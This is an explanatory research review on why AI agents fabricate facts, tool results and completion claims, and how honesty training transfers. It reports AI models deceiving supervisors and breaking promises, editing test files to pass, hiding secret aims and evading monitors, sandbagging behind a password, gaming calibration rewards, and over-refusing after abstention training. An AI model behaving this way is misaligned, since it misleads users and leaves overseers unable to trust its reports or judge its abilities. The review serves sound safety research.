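Research on coding has looked for a broader change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward-seeking, defined as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents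 swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described how a model behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate.

If the two copies behave alike, their beliefs about the grader make little difference, but if each does what its own documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader. The documents had to set two parties' wishes against each other. In early trials they described only one party's wishes, and when they said that European law favoured a coding style, a model built to please OpenAI's leaders inferred that the leaders must want that style too.

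Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, an agent had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding job. The early version broke its promise in 40% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In one example, the late version wrote in its reasoning that this was "explicit deception", then promised, used the tool and didn't tell the user.

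The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewarded completion. Most of the difference came from the documents about an honest grader. The late version may already have been acting as though finishing mattered most.

A second test gave similar results. An agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report, and the late version's behaviour again depended much more on what it believed about the grader. This resembles a false completion claim because the agent has the true figures and reports others, but the false figures are part of the task, not an account of the agent's own work.

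The change appeared even when the choice was harmless. Højmark and colleagues taught models that the grader preferred double quotation marks, or a certain way of building lists, and that users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the alternative. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leaders, so the models had not simply become more suggestible. The increase in siding with the grader was strong on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two. All the evidence about o3 comes from one training run.

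A change that affects both quotation marks and broken promises looks more like a general tendency than a habit learned on one kind of task. Højmark and colleagues accept that a narrow habit is also possible. For example, a model might learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without paying attention to graders in general.

To see how learning to cheat affects models, they tested two that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks scored only by tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. In a comparison based on how the models built lists, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests. Learning one way to cheat apparently made the models follow graders more closely in matters of style unrelated to cheating.

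Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) for the finding that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can lead to more serious misconduct, including on requests unlike those in training. This finding concerns misconduct, not factual accuracy. They also report that telling the model during training that the behaviour is wanted is a partial remedy, because it removes the conflict between what the model is rewarded for and what it believes its developers intend. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* adds that some shortcuts, once learned, can spread through further training or become harder to remove.

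### Why training might favour a general strategy

Following the grader earns reward under almost any scoring rule, so Højmark and colleagues expect models to discover this strategy and rely on it more as developers increase the amount of reinforcement learning. Ordinary training also has trouble removing the strategy, because a model that follows the grader scores as well as one that follows the developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

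Redwood Research's behavioural selection model describes such competition. In this model, a pattern of thought spreads in training to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training selects, but how likely it is at the end also depends on how likely it was before training. Inventing a typical value for an empty field needs very little thought, so it may appear early. Working out what a grader rewards requires knowing that graders exist and recognising signs of one, which is probably easier for more capable AI models.

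Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in the training tasks is one such pressure. This fits the earlier point that a general rule earns reward on more tasks than a habit tied to one kind of task.

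On this reasoning, training on GSM8K should be unlikely to teach a model to follow graders, because GSM8K contains only one kind of problem. The increase in invented tools after that training is better explained by something that even narrow training could teach, such as always giving an answer. The o3 run is more likely to have produced a general strategy, because frontier developers train on many kinds of task.

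In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the effect may be specific to o3. The method could also have failed. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make models act on the invented documents, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the documents didn't work.

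### Graded tasks and ordinary requests

Other experiments show that training a model on a narrow task can change unrelated behaviour. According to Astral Codex Ten, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to write insecure code. The model then suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines and recommended theft as a way to make money. Some of the same researchers trained another model to use 19th-century names for birds, and it began to express 19th-century opinions about women.

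The Anthropic experiment that confined cheating to tasks that looked graded had a different result. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a model, which they nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst environments they could find. It cheated on many graded tasks, but refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless a prompt said that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

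If transfer is limited in this way, a model trained on badly graded coding tasks might guess more often on a factual benchmark, where questions look like a quiz, but no more often when a user asks for someone's birthday in conversation. Its published hallucination rate would rise, although most of its users would see no difference. Users of coding agents might notice the effect, because a real job with a set of tests looks much like the training tasks.

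A model that does what it thinks its grader rewards may also fail at some tasks and not others. The late version of o3 almost always kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A similar model could learn that coding graders accept false reports and that quiz graders deduct points for wrong answers. It would then lie about its tests but decline to guess birthdays. The same disposition would cause both behaviors, yet training that made its work reports less honest would leave its factual answers unchanged.

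This makes it harder to test the prediction that bad coding graders will make a model decline fewer factual questions. If researchers train a model on coding tasks with a grader that accepts false reports and its factual answers stay the same, it may have learned a habit limited to coding reports, or it may be following what it believes about each grader. It would help to ask the same factual questions under different stated scoring rules, and to compare the model with a copy trained on the same tasks with an accurate grader. If the copies differ only in their coding reports, whatever the scoring rule, the badly graded copy has most likely learned the limited habit. If it also adjusts its factual answers more closely to the stated rule than the other copy does, the training has taught it something more general about pleasing graders.

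## Whether the model has noticed that its claim is unsupported

A model can try to hide a failure only if it registers, at some level, that something is missing. An agent that adds up half a sales table because the database sent only half can report the wrong total without concealing anything. In many cases between these two, the evidence against the claim is in the agent's context, but the agent hasn't noticed it. A learned habit of reporting success could produce false claims in these cases too, so a failure to notice is stronger evidence against concealment than against habit.

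Researchers can't rely on a model's own account of what it noticed alone, but they can vary its information and its instructions separately. If false claims become rarer when the model gets clearer information, it was probably missing that information. It already had enough information to be honest if changing only the instructions reduces them.

### Tools that fail with and without a warning

Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 jobs involving real files, databases, a local web server and a command line, and made a chosen tool call go wrong. Every job had another way to reach the right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each agent's final answer with the correct one. Across 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents answered correctly in 45.6% and fabricated an answer in 17.3%. In the other 37.1%, they reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, which Kaynar and colleagues count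 as honest failure.

The table shows six of the nine kinds of fault. The last column gives the number of fabrications divided by the number of runs that did not end in a correct answer.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 37% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
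| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 20% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 14% |

Partial data, such as a truncated table, led to far more fabrication than any other fault. The 38.3% figure is probably too low for data that really was incomplete, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. A permission denial nearly always kept the agent from the right answer, but the agent usually admitted it.

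Timeouts don't quite fit the pattern. A timeout produces a visible error, yet agents that failed after a timeout fabricated as often as those that failed after malformed output. Kaynar and colleagues also count any specific wrong answer as a fabrication, so some of these cases may be arithmetic mistakes.

The faults differ in other ways, such as whether retrying can help, so Kaynar and colleagues ran another experiment in which the same call failed in the same job and only the returned content varied.

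| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The share of honest failures hardly changed. An explicit denial mostly turned wrong answers into right ones, presumably because agents that knew about the problem looked for the data elsewhere. Missing information explains this better than a drive to appear successful does, since the rewards for looking successful were the same whatever the tool returned. The effect varied between models. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% of runs with partial data to zero with a denial, while the small Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

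Differences between faults explained 6.1% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and differences between models explained 3.8%. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model. That is true of these faults and these four models, but about 90% of the variation comes from the jobs, chance, and combinations of fault and model.

Results from two of the models also show that the fault can't fully explain the fabrication. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered about equally often, with 67.6% and 62.9% of runs correct. But when they failed, DeepSeek fabricated about 17% of the time and Haiku about 51%. They faced the same faults, so they must have differed either in how well they noticed problems or in what they did about them.

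### Agents that did not look again

Among runs with faults that retrying could not fix, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% and failed honestly in 82.2%. Fabrication was more common, at 20.7%, among agents that repeated the call once or not at all. These results don't support the explanation that agents fabricate because they run short of steps after retrying a broken tool many times.

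These results don't show that retrying makes agents honest, because a truncated table arrives without an error. The agent has no visibly failing call to repeat, so those runs are counted among the ones with few retries whatever the agent does. After permission and login errors, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

Counting partial and malformed data separately gives better evidence of silent ingestion. In 554 of the 609 runs where one of these faults occurred, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. In most of these runs, the agent seems to have accepted the bad data the first time it saw it. The remaining 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call again would have helped.

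### What an instruction to be honest changed

Kaynar and colleagues then kept the same faults and added a short instruction telling the model to report when data was unavailable and never to invent a value. Overall, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and the share of correct answers barely changed. The results for individual faults are much more informative than these overall figures.

| Fault | Fabricated, ordinary instructions | Fabricated, told to be honest |
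|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial data | 38% | 40% |

An instruction to be honest removed more than half of the fabrications that followed a permission denial, but it made no difference when agents received partial data. The agents that were denied permission had seen the error message and could have reported it without the instruction. They may have been trying to look successful, or they may have assumed that the user would prefer a guess to nothing. The simplest explanation for the partial-data result is that most of those agents did not know they had anything to report. A drive strong enough to override the request for honesty might also produce that result, but the same request worked well when the failure was visible.

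Even outside checks often missed fabrication when the data was partial. Kaynar and colleagues added a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to watch each run, and a program that checked the final answer against the tool outputs. This reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the agent received partial data. The watching model acted only after an error had appeared, so it never intervened in 224 of 324 runs with partial data. The program also helped little, because a total calculated from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received.

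### Unusable values in plain sight

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* describes a simpler test in which a tool never returns the value the user asked for. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to look up a single fact, such as an account balance, in an invented company system. When the tool reported an error, the model's answers were never dishonest under the main set of instructions. When the tool reported success but returned something unusable, 45.3% of answers were dishonest if the value had been replaced by the word "REDACTED" and 23.3% if it was garbled.

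Truncated output led to dishonest answers in only 3.5% of cases in the account test, but partial data was the worst fault in Kaynar and colleagues' study. The difference depends on whether the remaining data looks like an answer. In the account test, truncation removed the only value that mattered and left an obvious gap. In the sales table, it left enough rows to calculate a believable total.

Fabricated answers about redacted values are harder to attribute to missing information, since the model could read the placeholder. Some of these answers may have been fairly harmless, because the test counts "The balance is [REDACTED]" as a fabrication. But with the same tool outputs, removing an instruction to base the answer on the value returned by the tool lowered the fabrication rate for redacted values from 45.3% to 30.2%.

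The model could recognise these failures when it had to. The researchers told it to write a status line, "OK" or "FAILED", before answering, and listed what counted as failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87% across all the faults. When the model wrote "FAILED", the answer that followed was honest more than 99% of the time. This may not mean that the model had noticed the problem without the status line, because having to classify the output may have made it check.

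### Why reasoning seems to help in one study and hurt in another

Kaynar and colleagues also had the agents act without writing out any reasoning first. Fabrication rose by 8.3 percentage points to 25.6%, and rose for every model and every fault. But in *The Reasoning Trap*, which differs from this experiment in almost every respect, training a model to reason before acting made it invent missing tools much more often.

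| | Kaynar and colleagues | *The Reasoning Trap* |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Finished agents stopped writing out their reasoning | Training required a model to write out its reasoning |
| The model's weights | Unchanged | Changed by reinforcement learning |
| The tools | Present, but one call failed | Missing or irrelevant |
| What counted as a failure | A wrong answer after the fault | An invented tool or the use of an irrelevant one |

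Without reasoning, the agents got about as many answers right (45.5%, against 45.6% with reasoning), but honest failures fell from 37.1% to about 29%. Writing out the reasoning had therefore turned some would-be fabrications into admissions without helping the agents solve more jobs. That makes sense if reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that the data looks incomplete. The effect was large even for partial data, where fabrication rose from 38% to 52% without reasoning. Some agents could evidently spot incomplete data, even though telling them to be honest had not made them do so.

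In *The Reasoning Trap*, the model had no tool output to inspect. It only had to detect that it lacked the tool, but its training had rewarded it for reasoning towards a tool call, so extra reasoning could produce a more elaborate fabrication. The results of both experiments may hold, because reasoning can help a trained model catch a problem, while the training that teaches it to reason can also teach it to continue despite one.

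The Qwen3 results in the previous section partly fit this reading, but the smaller model's trouble with irrelevant tools suggests that the task type matters as well as the training. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the trained model partial data and switching its reasoning on and off.

### Answers written before the tool could run

Software around the model can also cause invented results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* examined 13 models on simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. The models wrote each tool request as a line beginning "Action" and finished with a line beginning "Final Answer". Nothing forced a model to stop after the action and wait for the tool's result. If it wrote both lines at once, the software accepted the final answer and ended the run without calling the tool.

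In 462 of the 469 runs where a proprietary model got no tool output, the model wrote an action and a final answer in the same piece of text. It had written what it expected the tool to return. Across all 13 models, the share of runs with invented results ranged from 0% to 42.5%, and it was highest in models that often ended a run this way. Tool use also depended heavily on the interface. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with the software used in these runs, but in 93.5% with a built-in format for tool calls.

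No call had failed yet, so these models were not covering up a failure. A language model continues text in a familiar pattern, and in this format a result and an answer usually follow an action. Stopping the model after each action would prevent much of the problem without changing its training or honesty.

The interface explains why the tool didn't run, but not fully why the model stated a result. In runs without a tool call, neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor GPT-4o-mini had any tool output to rely on, but they invented results at different rates. By one automatic judge's count, Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 131 of 190 such runs and GPT-4o-mini in 29 of 120. Other responses included placeholders, refusals and statements of what the model was about to do.

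### When the agent's own record contradicts it

The best evidence that agents notice when their claims are unsupported comes from cases where the problem was hard to miss. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks in which a tool was broken or missing, or a file did not contain what the user needed. In one group of tasks, the user attached a file and said it held all the necessary information, but every tool for reading it returned an error. GPT-4.1, the most honest model on these tasks, answered without mentioning the failure in 27.5% of cases, and Kimi K2 did so in 97.5%.

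The two studies count different things, so these rates don't necessarily contradict the honest behaviour that Kaynar and colleagues found after permission denials. An agent that can't open a file might find the right answer elsewhere and not mention the switch. Kaynar and colleagues would count that as correct, while Guo and colleagues would count it as deceptive because the user believes the answer came from the file. Some of Guo and colleagues' tasks also required a strict format, such as a choice between listed answers, which they found made undisclosed failures more common. Some agents may therefore have said nothing about a failure because the format left no obvious place to explain it.

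Other behaviour in the same tests is harder to excuse. When users asked agents to download a document without giving them a download tool, some agents wrote a document themselves, saved it under the requested name and treated it as the download. Guo and colleagues didn't count this as deception if the agent told the user or the file hinted that it was synthetic. These agents had the text they wrote in their context, so they did not mistake incomplete data for complete data. They may still not have clearly intended to deceive, if they were imitating the usual result of a successful download.

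*DecepEval* (2026) contains cases where the agent had explicitly identified the problem. In one security task, an agent recognised that it had failed to access the system it needed, that it did not know whether a credential had been revoked, and that the required independent check was incomplete, but its instructions urged it to report success. In a coding task, the instructions warned that an honest report of unmodified code would lower the agent's score, and the agent overstated what it had finished even though it understood the defect. Deception was more common with such pressure than without it in all three types of task. These cases show that an agent can notice that a claim is unsupported and still make it, but the pressure came from the instructions, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

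Smyth and colleagues studied agents that were under no such pressure. Those that had read less than a tenth of the material still claimed to have reviewed everything about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If the agents had just lost track of a few files, false claims should have been concentrated among agents that had nearly finished.

Greenblatt's agents admitted that their work was unfinished as soon as he asked. In the Redwood Research post, he takes this as a sign that a model "might know at some level" that it had not finished. But the question may have made the model check for the first time, as the status line may have done. An admission afterwards shows that the information was available, but only evidence from before the agent's report, such as a remark in its reasoning, would show that the agent had already used it.

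### Whether models know what they don't know

When a model states a wrong birthday, nothing in the transcript contradicts it, so the only possible sign of the error is the model's own uncertainty. Models do have some such uncertainty. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence, including work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that the probabilities larger models give to their answers on multiple-choice questions match reasonably well how often those answers are right, if the format is suitable. They also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer. GPT-5-mini's behaviour on SimpleQA also suggests this, since it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

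The signal may miss some hallucinations. The same review cites Lindsey and colleagues, who found that one mechanism in a model registers whether it knows of a person or thing, while separate mechanisms retrieve the facts. A model could therefore recognize a person's name without having their birthday stored. It would then guess the birthday without any warning that it was guessing, even if it had no drive to appear successful.

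A model may also have a signal that its claim is unsupported without reporting it. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) attributes phrases such as "I'm not sure about this" to training on human feedback rather than to learning to predict text. It describes a model trained only on Classical Chinese and tested on real and invented historical events. Because this model had no training in admitting ignorance, the test can show whether the habit appears without such training. If a model can detect its ignorance but has never learned to express it, it could answer confidently without lacking self-knowledge or having a motive to deceive.

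A method in *AwarenessBench* (2026) could help count the guesses that a model recognises as guesses. The model answers a question and is then asked, in a separate turn, whether it was able to answer correctly, yes or no. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong birthdays and then answers "no" for 70 of them. Those 70 might come from a drive to appear successful, and the other 30 would look more like honest mistakes. As with Greenblatt's agents, though, the second question may prompt a doubt that the model didn't have when it first answered.

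### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Ordinary tests of factual accuracy can't tell a lie from a mistake. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them by first establishing what a model believes. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about it neutrally three times, and if the answer is yes or no, they add two related questions to check for consistency. They also give the model a situation in which the truth is inconvenient, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that would prefer another figure. A language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims.

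| The model's neutral answers | Its answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and true | The same | Accurate and honest |
| Consistent but false | The same | Inaccurate but honest |
| Consistent | Different | A lie |
| Consistent | No clear claim | Evasive, not counted as a lie |
| Inconsistent or missing | Any | No belief, not counted as a lie |

Ten leading models of early 2025 lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but somewhat less honest (−0.60). If lies and factual errors both came mainly from a lack of knowledge, they should have declined together. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty mostly to design choices and fine-tuning.

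A check on the benchmark's method removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true. In cases where GPT-4o had been clearly honest or clearly lying, its replies matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time. This is better evidence that the model had noticed its claim was false than an admission alone would be, because its answers to neutral questions had already shown that it believed something else.

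The benchmark provides less evidence about what models do without pressure. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark's six kinds of prompt include requests for disinformation and drafts that already contain falsehoods. A model that complies may be following instructions rather than trying to make its own work look good. The prompts closest to the failures discussed here test whether a model will invent statistics or stand by an earlier falsehood.

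MASK also leaves out many factual hallucinations by design. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so MASK would record it as having no belief about the date, and none of the three answers could count as a lie. But a model that registers that it is guessing can still mislead someone, even if it does not believe its answer is false.

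## Whether training or prompting against one failure reduces the others

Several research groups have trained or prompted models to be more honest, but most have measured only one of the three failures.

### The ideal test

Suppose researchers make four copies of a model that has all three failures. They train one copy only to stop inventing facts, another only to stop inventing tool results, and a third only to stop making false completion claims. The fourth copy gets the same amount of training on unrelated material, because any further training can change a model's behavior. They then test every copy for all three failures. If one disposition causes all three failures and the training weakens it, each of the first three copies should improve on everything. If the causes are separate, each should improve mainly on the failure it was trained against.

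The researchers would also have to measure how willing each copy is to act. A model that refused every request would never invent a fact or misreport a job, so it would score perfectly on all three tests. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw something close to this in *TruthRL* when they tested R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it always gets wrong. They trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on factual questions, then tested it on GSM8K's school word problems. Wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 6.4%, but correct answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%, because the model now declined 91.3% of the problems.

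Different kinds of refusal can also affect each other. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Son and colleagues steered models towards refusing either because they lacked knowledge or because a request was unsafe. Both kinds of steering increased needless refusals by a similar amount. The ideal test therefore needs answerable questions, working tools and jobs the agent can finish, as well as cases where it should admit failure. Researchers could adapt *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, which counts both refusing and asking for clarification as valid responses.

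Researchers should also score the model's first answer or report, before anyone asks whether it was true. A model that invents a test run and admits it when questioned has become easier to check, but it has still made the false claim.

Prompting experiments likewise need an instruction that names only one failure. If researchers tell a model to be honest about everything and all three failures decline, the result is weak evidence of a common cause, because the instruction covered all three. Kaynar and colleagues' instruction came close to naming one failure, since it concerned only unavailable data, but they measured its effect only on fabrication after tool faults. It reduced that fabrication mainly when the fault was visible.

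### Rewarding admissions of ignorance

Most of the relevant work trains models to answer factual questions only when they are likely to be right. Wei and colleagues did this by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained another copy with 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know".

The training algorithm was GRPO, as in the GSM8K experiment. Suppose one attempt at a question gives a wrong answer and another says "I don't know". With the two-level score, both get −1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. With the three-level score, "I don't know" scores higher than the wrong answer, so training makes it more likely. If a third attempt is correct, it scores higher than both, so training still favours answering when the model can sometimes find the answer.

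The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory. All the training questions came from one of the four sets.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-level score | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Three-level score | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

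The model declined about equally often with R-Tuning and with the three-level score, but it kept far more of its correct answers with the three-level score. It had evidently learned something about which questions it could answer, rather than declining at random. When the researchers supplied retrieved documents, wrong answers on the set used for training fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

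When "I don't know" earned half a point instead of nothing, wrong answers in the version with documents fell further, to 15.8%, but correct answers also fell, from 56.6% to 50.5%. This is the problem described earlier, in which too much credit for admitting failure discourages real attempts.

The three-level score also helped slightly on GSM8K, although training included no mathematics. Wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, while the share of problems the model declined rose from 0.7% to 2.7%, so nearly half of this drop came from more correct answers. This is transfer from one subject to another, but the experiments did not include invented tool results or work reports.

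Other methods train a model to state its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty, the Brier score, to the usual reward for a correct answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.57 when it states 90% confidence and 0.21 when it states 30%. In these experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made models' stated confidence less accurate, and adding the Brier score made it more accurate.

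A model can guess every birthday and still be well calibrated, as long as it attaches very low confidence to each guess. Whether this counts as factual hallucination depends on whether the user sees the confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that the method also gives the model a new score to exploit. A model might deliberately answer wrongly and report zero confidence, which guarantees that its confidence is accurate.

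A short calculation shows when this pays. Let *p* be the chance that the model's best answer is right and *w* the weight on the Brier penalty. If the model gives its best answer and states its confidence accurately, it earns on average

*p* − *w* × *p*(1 − *p*).

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores exactly 0, so it is the better choice when *w* is greater than 1/(1 − *p*). With a weight of 1, this never happens if the model has any chance of being right. With a weight of 3, it happens whenever that chance is below two thirds. Training meant to make a model report its uncertainty accurately could then teach it to withhold its best answer.

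Newer methods try to reward admissions of ignorance only when a question is beyond the model. *REIN* (2026) has a model attempt each question 16 times and treats the question as within reach if any attempt is correct. *CalibraRL* (2026) combines a penalty for misplaced confidence with a reward for declining to answer that varies by question. Removing either part made the models' answers less truthful on average. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) measures false claims in biographies and short answers and also checks whether the model has lost general abilities, so it comes closer to the ideal test. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training a small model on mathematics also improved its calibration on SimpleQA's factual questions.

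All of this is transfer from one set of questions to another. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reviews six methods of this kind, including the three-level score, and notes that all six use tasks with something definite to check, such as a missing premise or a known answer.

Research on search agents comes closest to addressing fabricated tool results, because these agents use a tool. According to *BAPO* (2026), agents that learn to search through reinforcement learning almost never say "I don't know". *BAPO* rewards them for saying it when none of a group of attempts finds the answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) likewise lets a search agent finish with either an answer or an admission that the evidence is insufficient. But both methods address how the agent ends its search, so an agent could learn to decline more questions without reporting its search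 results any more truthfully.

The benefit may not carry over to tools. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* observes that in earlier work on abstention, the model's reason to decline came from the wording, the topic or an instruction. When a tool fails, the request is ordinary and the problem appears only in the tool's output. A model may have learned to spot obscure questions, which would not help it notice that a tool returned only half of a sales table.

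Developers can reward true answers because they can check them, but they can't see what a model believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that rewarding true answers may still produce an agent that is dishonest in situations unlike its training. One such situation is reporting on work that no one has time to check.

### Admitting errors and disclosing secret aims

In one surprising case, training a model to admit false answers to factual questions transferred to agentic work. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short conversations about them. In each conversation, the model gave one of the answers, was asked whether it was true, and replied honestly. Each question appeared once with each answer, so the model learned to give a false answer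 half the time and then admit it.

The researchers tested the model on four long tasks, each with a secret aim. In one, the agent had to arrange travel for conference visitors, but its instructions told it to book only American Airlines flights, even though these cost far more, and never to reveal this. Afterwards, an interviewer asked whether the agent had a hidden aim and, if so, what it was.

The F1 score for detection runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model admits to most of its secret aims and seldom claims one it does not have. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret aim and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. The fine-tuned model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

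This is broad generalization from 770 short conversations about school subjects, but the experiment differs from the ideal test in two important respects. First, the researchers measured whether the agent disclosed an aim that someone had given it, and an agent that overstates its work has usually been given no such aim. Second, after the training the agent still carried out its secret aims and evaded a monitoring model about as often as before.

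Part of the effect may come from a weaker tendency to follow instructions rather than from greater honesty. The agent had been told to keep its aim secret, so it had to disobey to confess. On a separate test in which a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, the fine-tuned model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this weaker tendency contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main reason for them.

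They also varied the training to find out what made it transfer. When they supplied the false answers as part of the conversation and trained the model only on the admissions, most of the transfer disappeared. Detection dropped sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of the four. Telling the model in the prompt to produce a false answer partly restored the effect. It seems the model had to learn to admit errors it produced itself rather than errors it was given.

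A further experiment used very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 kept giving the same wrong answer. Training the model to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted what it apparently believed, produced little transfer to the secret aims. Much of the transfer returned when the researchers trained it to call the answer true. The transfer seems to have depended more on the model reporting what it believes than on its being right.

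Chaurasia, Tan and Li got a disappointing result when they trained a model to admit its genuine mistakes (*Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, 2026). They trained GPT-4.1 either on wrong answers it had actually given or, as in the original method, on wrong answers it never gave by itself. In both versions, the model learned to give the wrong answer and then admit that it was wrong.

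Training on the model's genuine mistakes transferred much less than training on supplied errors. One test instructed the model to defend an answer and hide any mistake, then measured how much more often it confessed after wrong answers than after right ones. The gap was 48 points for the model trained on supplied errors, but only 5 points for the model trained on its genuine mistakes, which was no better than before training. The difference between the two models was even larger on secret aims.

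Supplied errors came at a high price in factual accuracy. The researchers took SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly and asked them again.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Wrong answers on questions it had got right |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9% |
| Trained on its genuine mistakes | 11% |
| Trained on supplied errors | 48% |
| Trained with the original *Spilling the Beans* method | 43% |

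The original method therefore made the model far more willing to confess but also far more likely to state false facts, so making a model more willing to admit errors does not necessarily reduce how often it makes them. This is at most weak evidence against a common cause, because the training directly taught the model to give false answers.

The difference in transfer remains unexplained. The model may have partly believed its genuine mistakes, so it could not use what it knew to admit them, as it could when admitting a lie. But Chaurasia and colleagues found almost the same transfer whether the model had given the wrong answer rarely or most of the time. All of their results come from GPT-4.1, mostly from a single training run for each version.

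### General honesty training

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, came closer to the ideal test in one way, because they measured several kinds of dishonesty after the same training. They built five settings at Anthropic in which a Claude model stated things it apparently knew to be false, and took their training examples from outside those settings. In half of the examples, a model admitted to having harmful instructions, and in the other half, it admitted that its previous answer had been a lie.

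This training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for a completely honest mode raised it to 65%. The table shows the results in each setting with both the training and the prompt.

| What the model was dishonest about | Result with training and prompt |
|---|---|
| A known fact, when its assigned role made the truth inconvenient (from MASK) | About 80% honest or better |
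| The answer to a multiple-choice question, when the user implied a harmful purpose | About 80% honest or better |
| An encoded instruction that it was secretly following | About 80% honest or better |
| Its ability in mathematics, which it showed only when given a password | Recovered 58% of its full performance |
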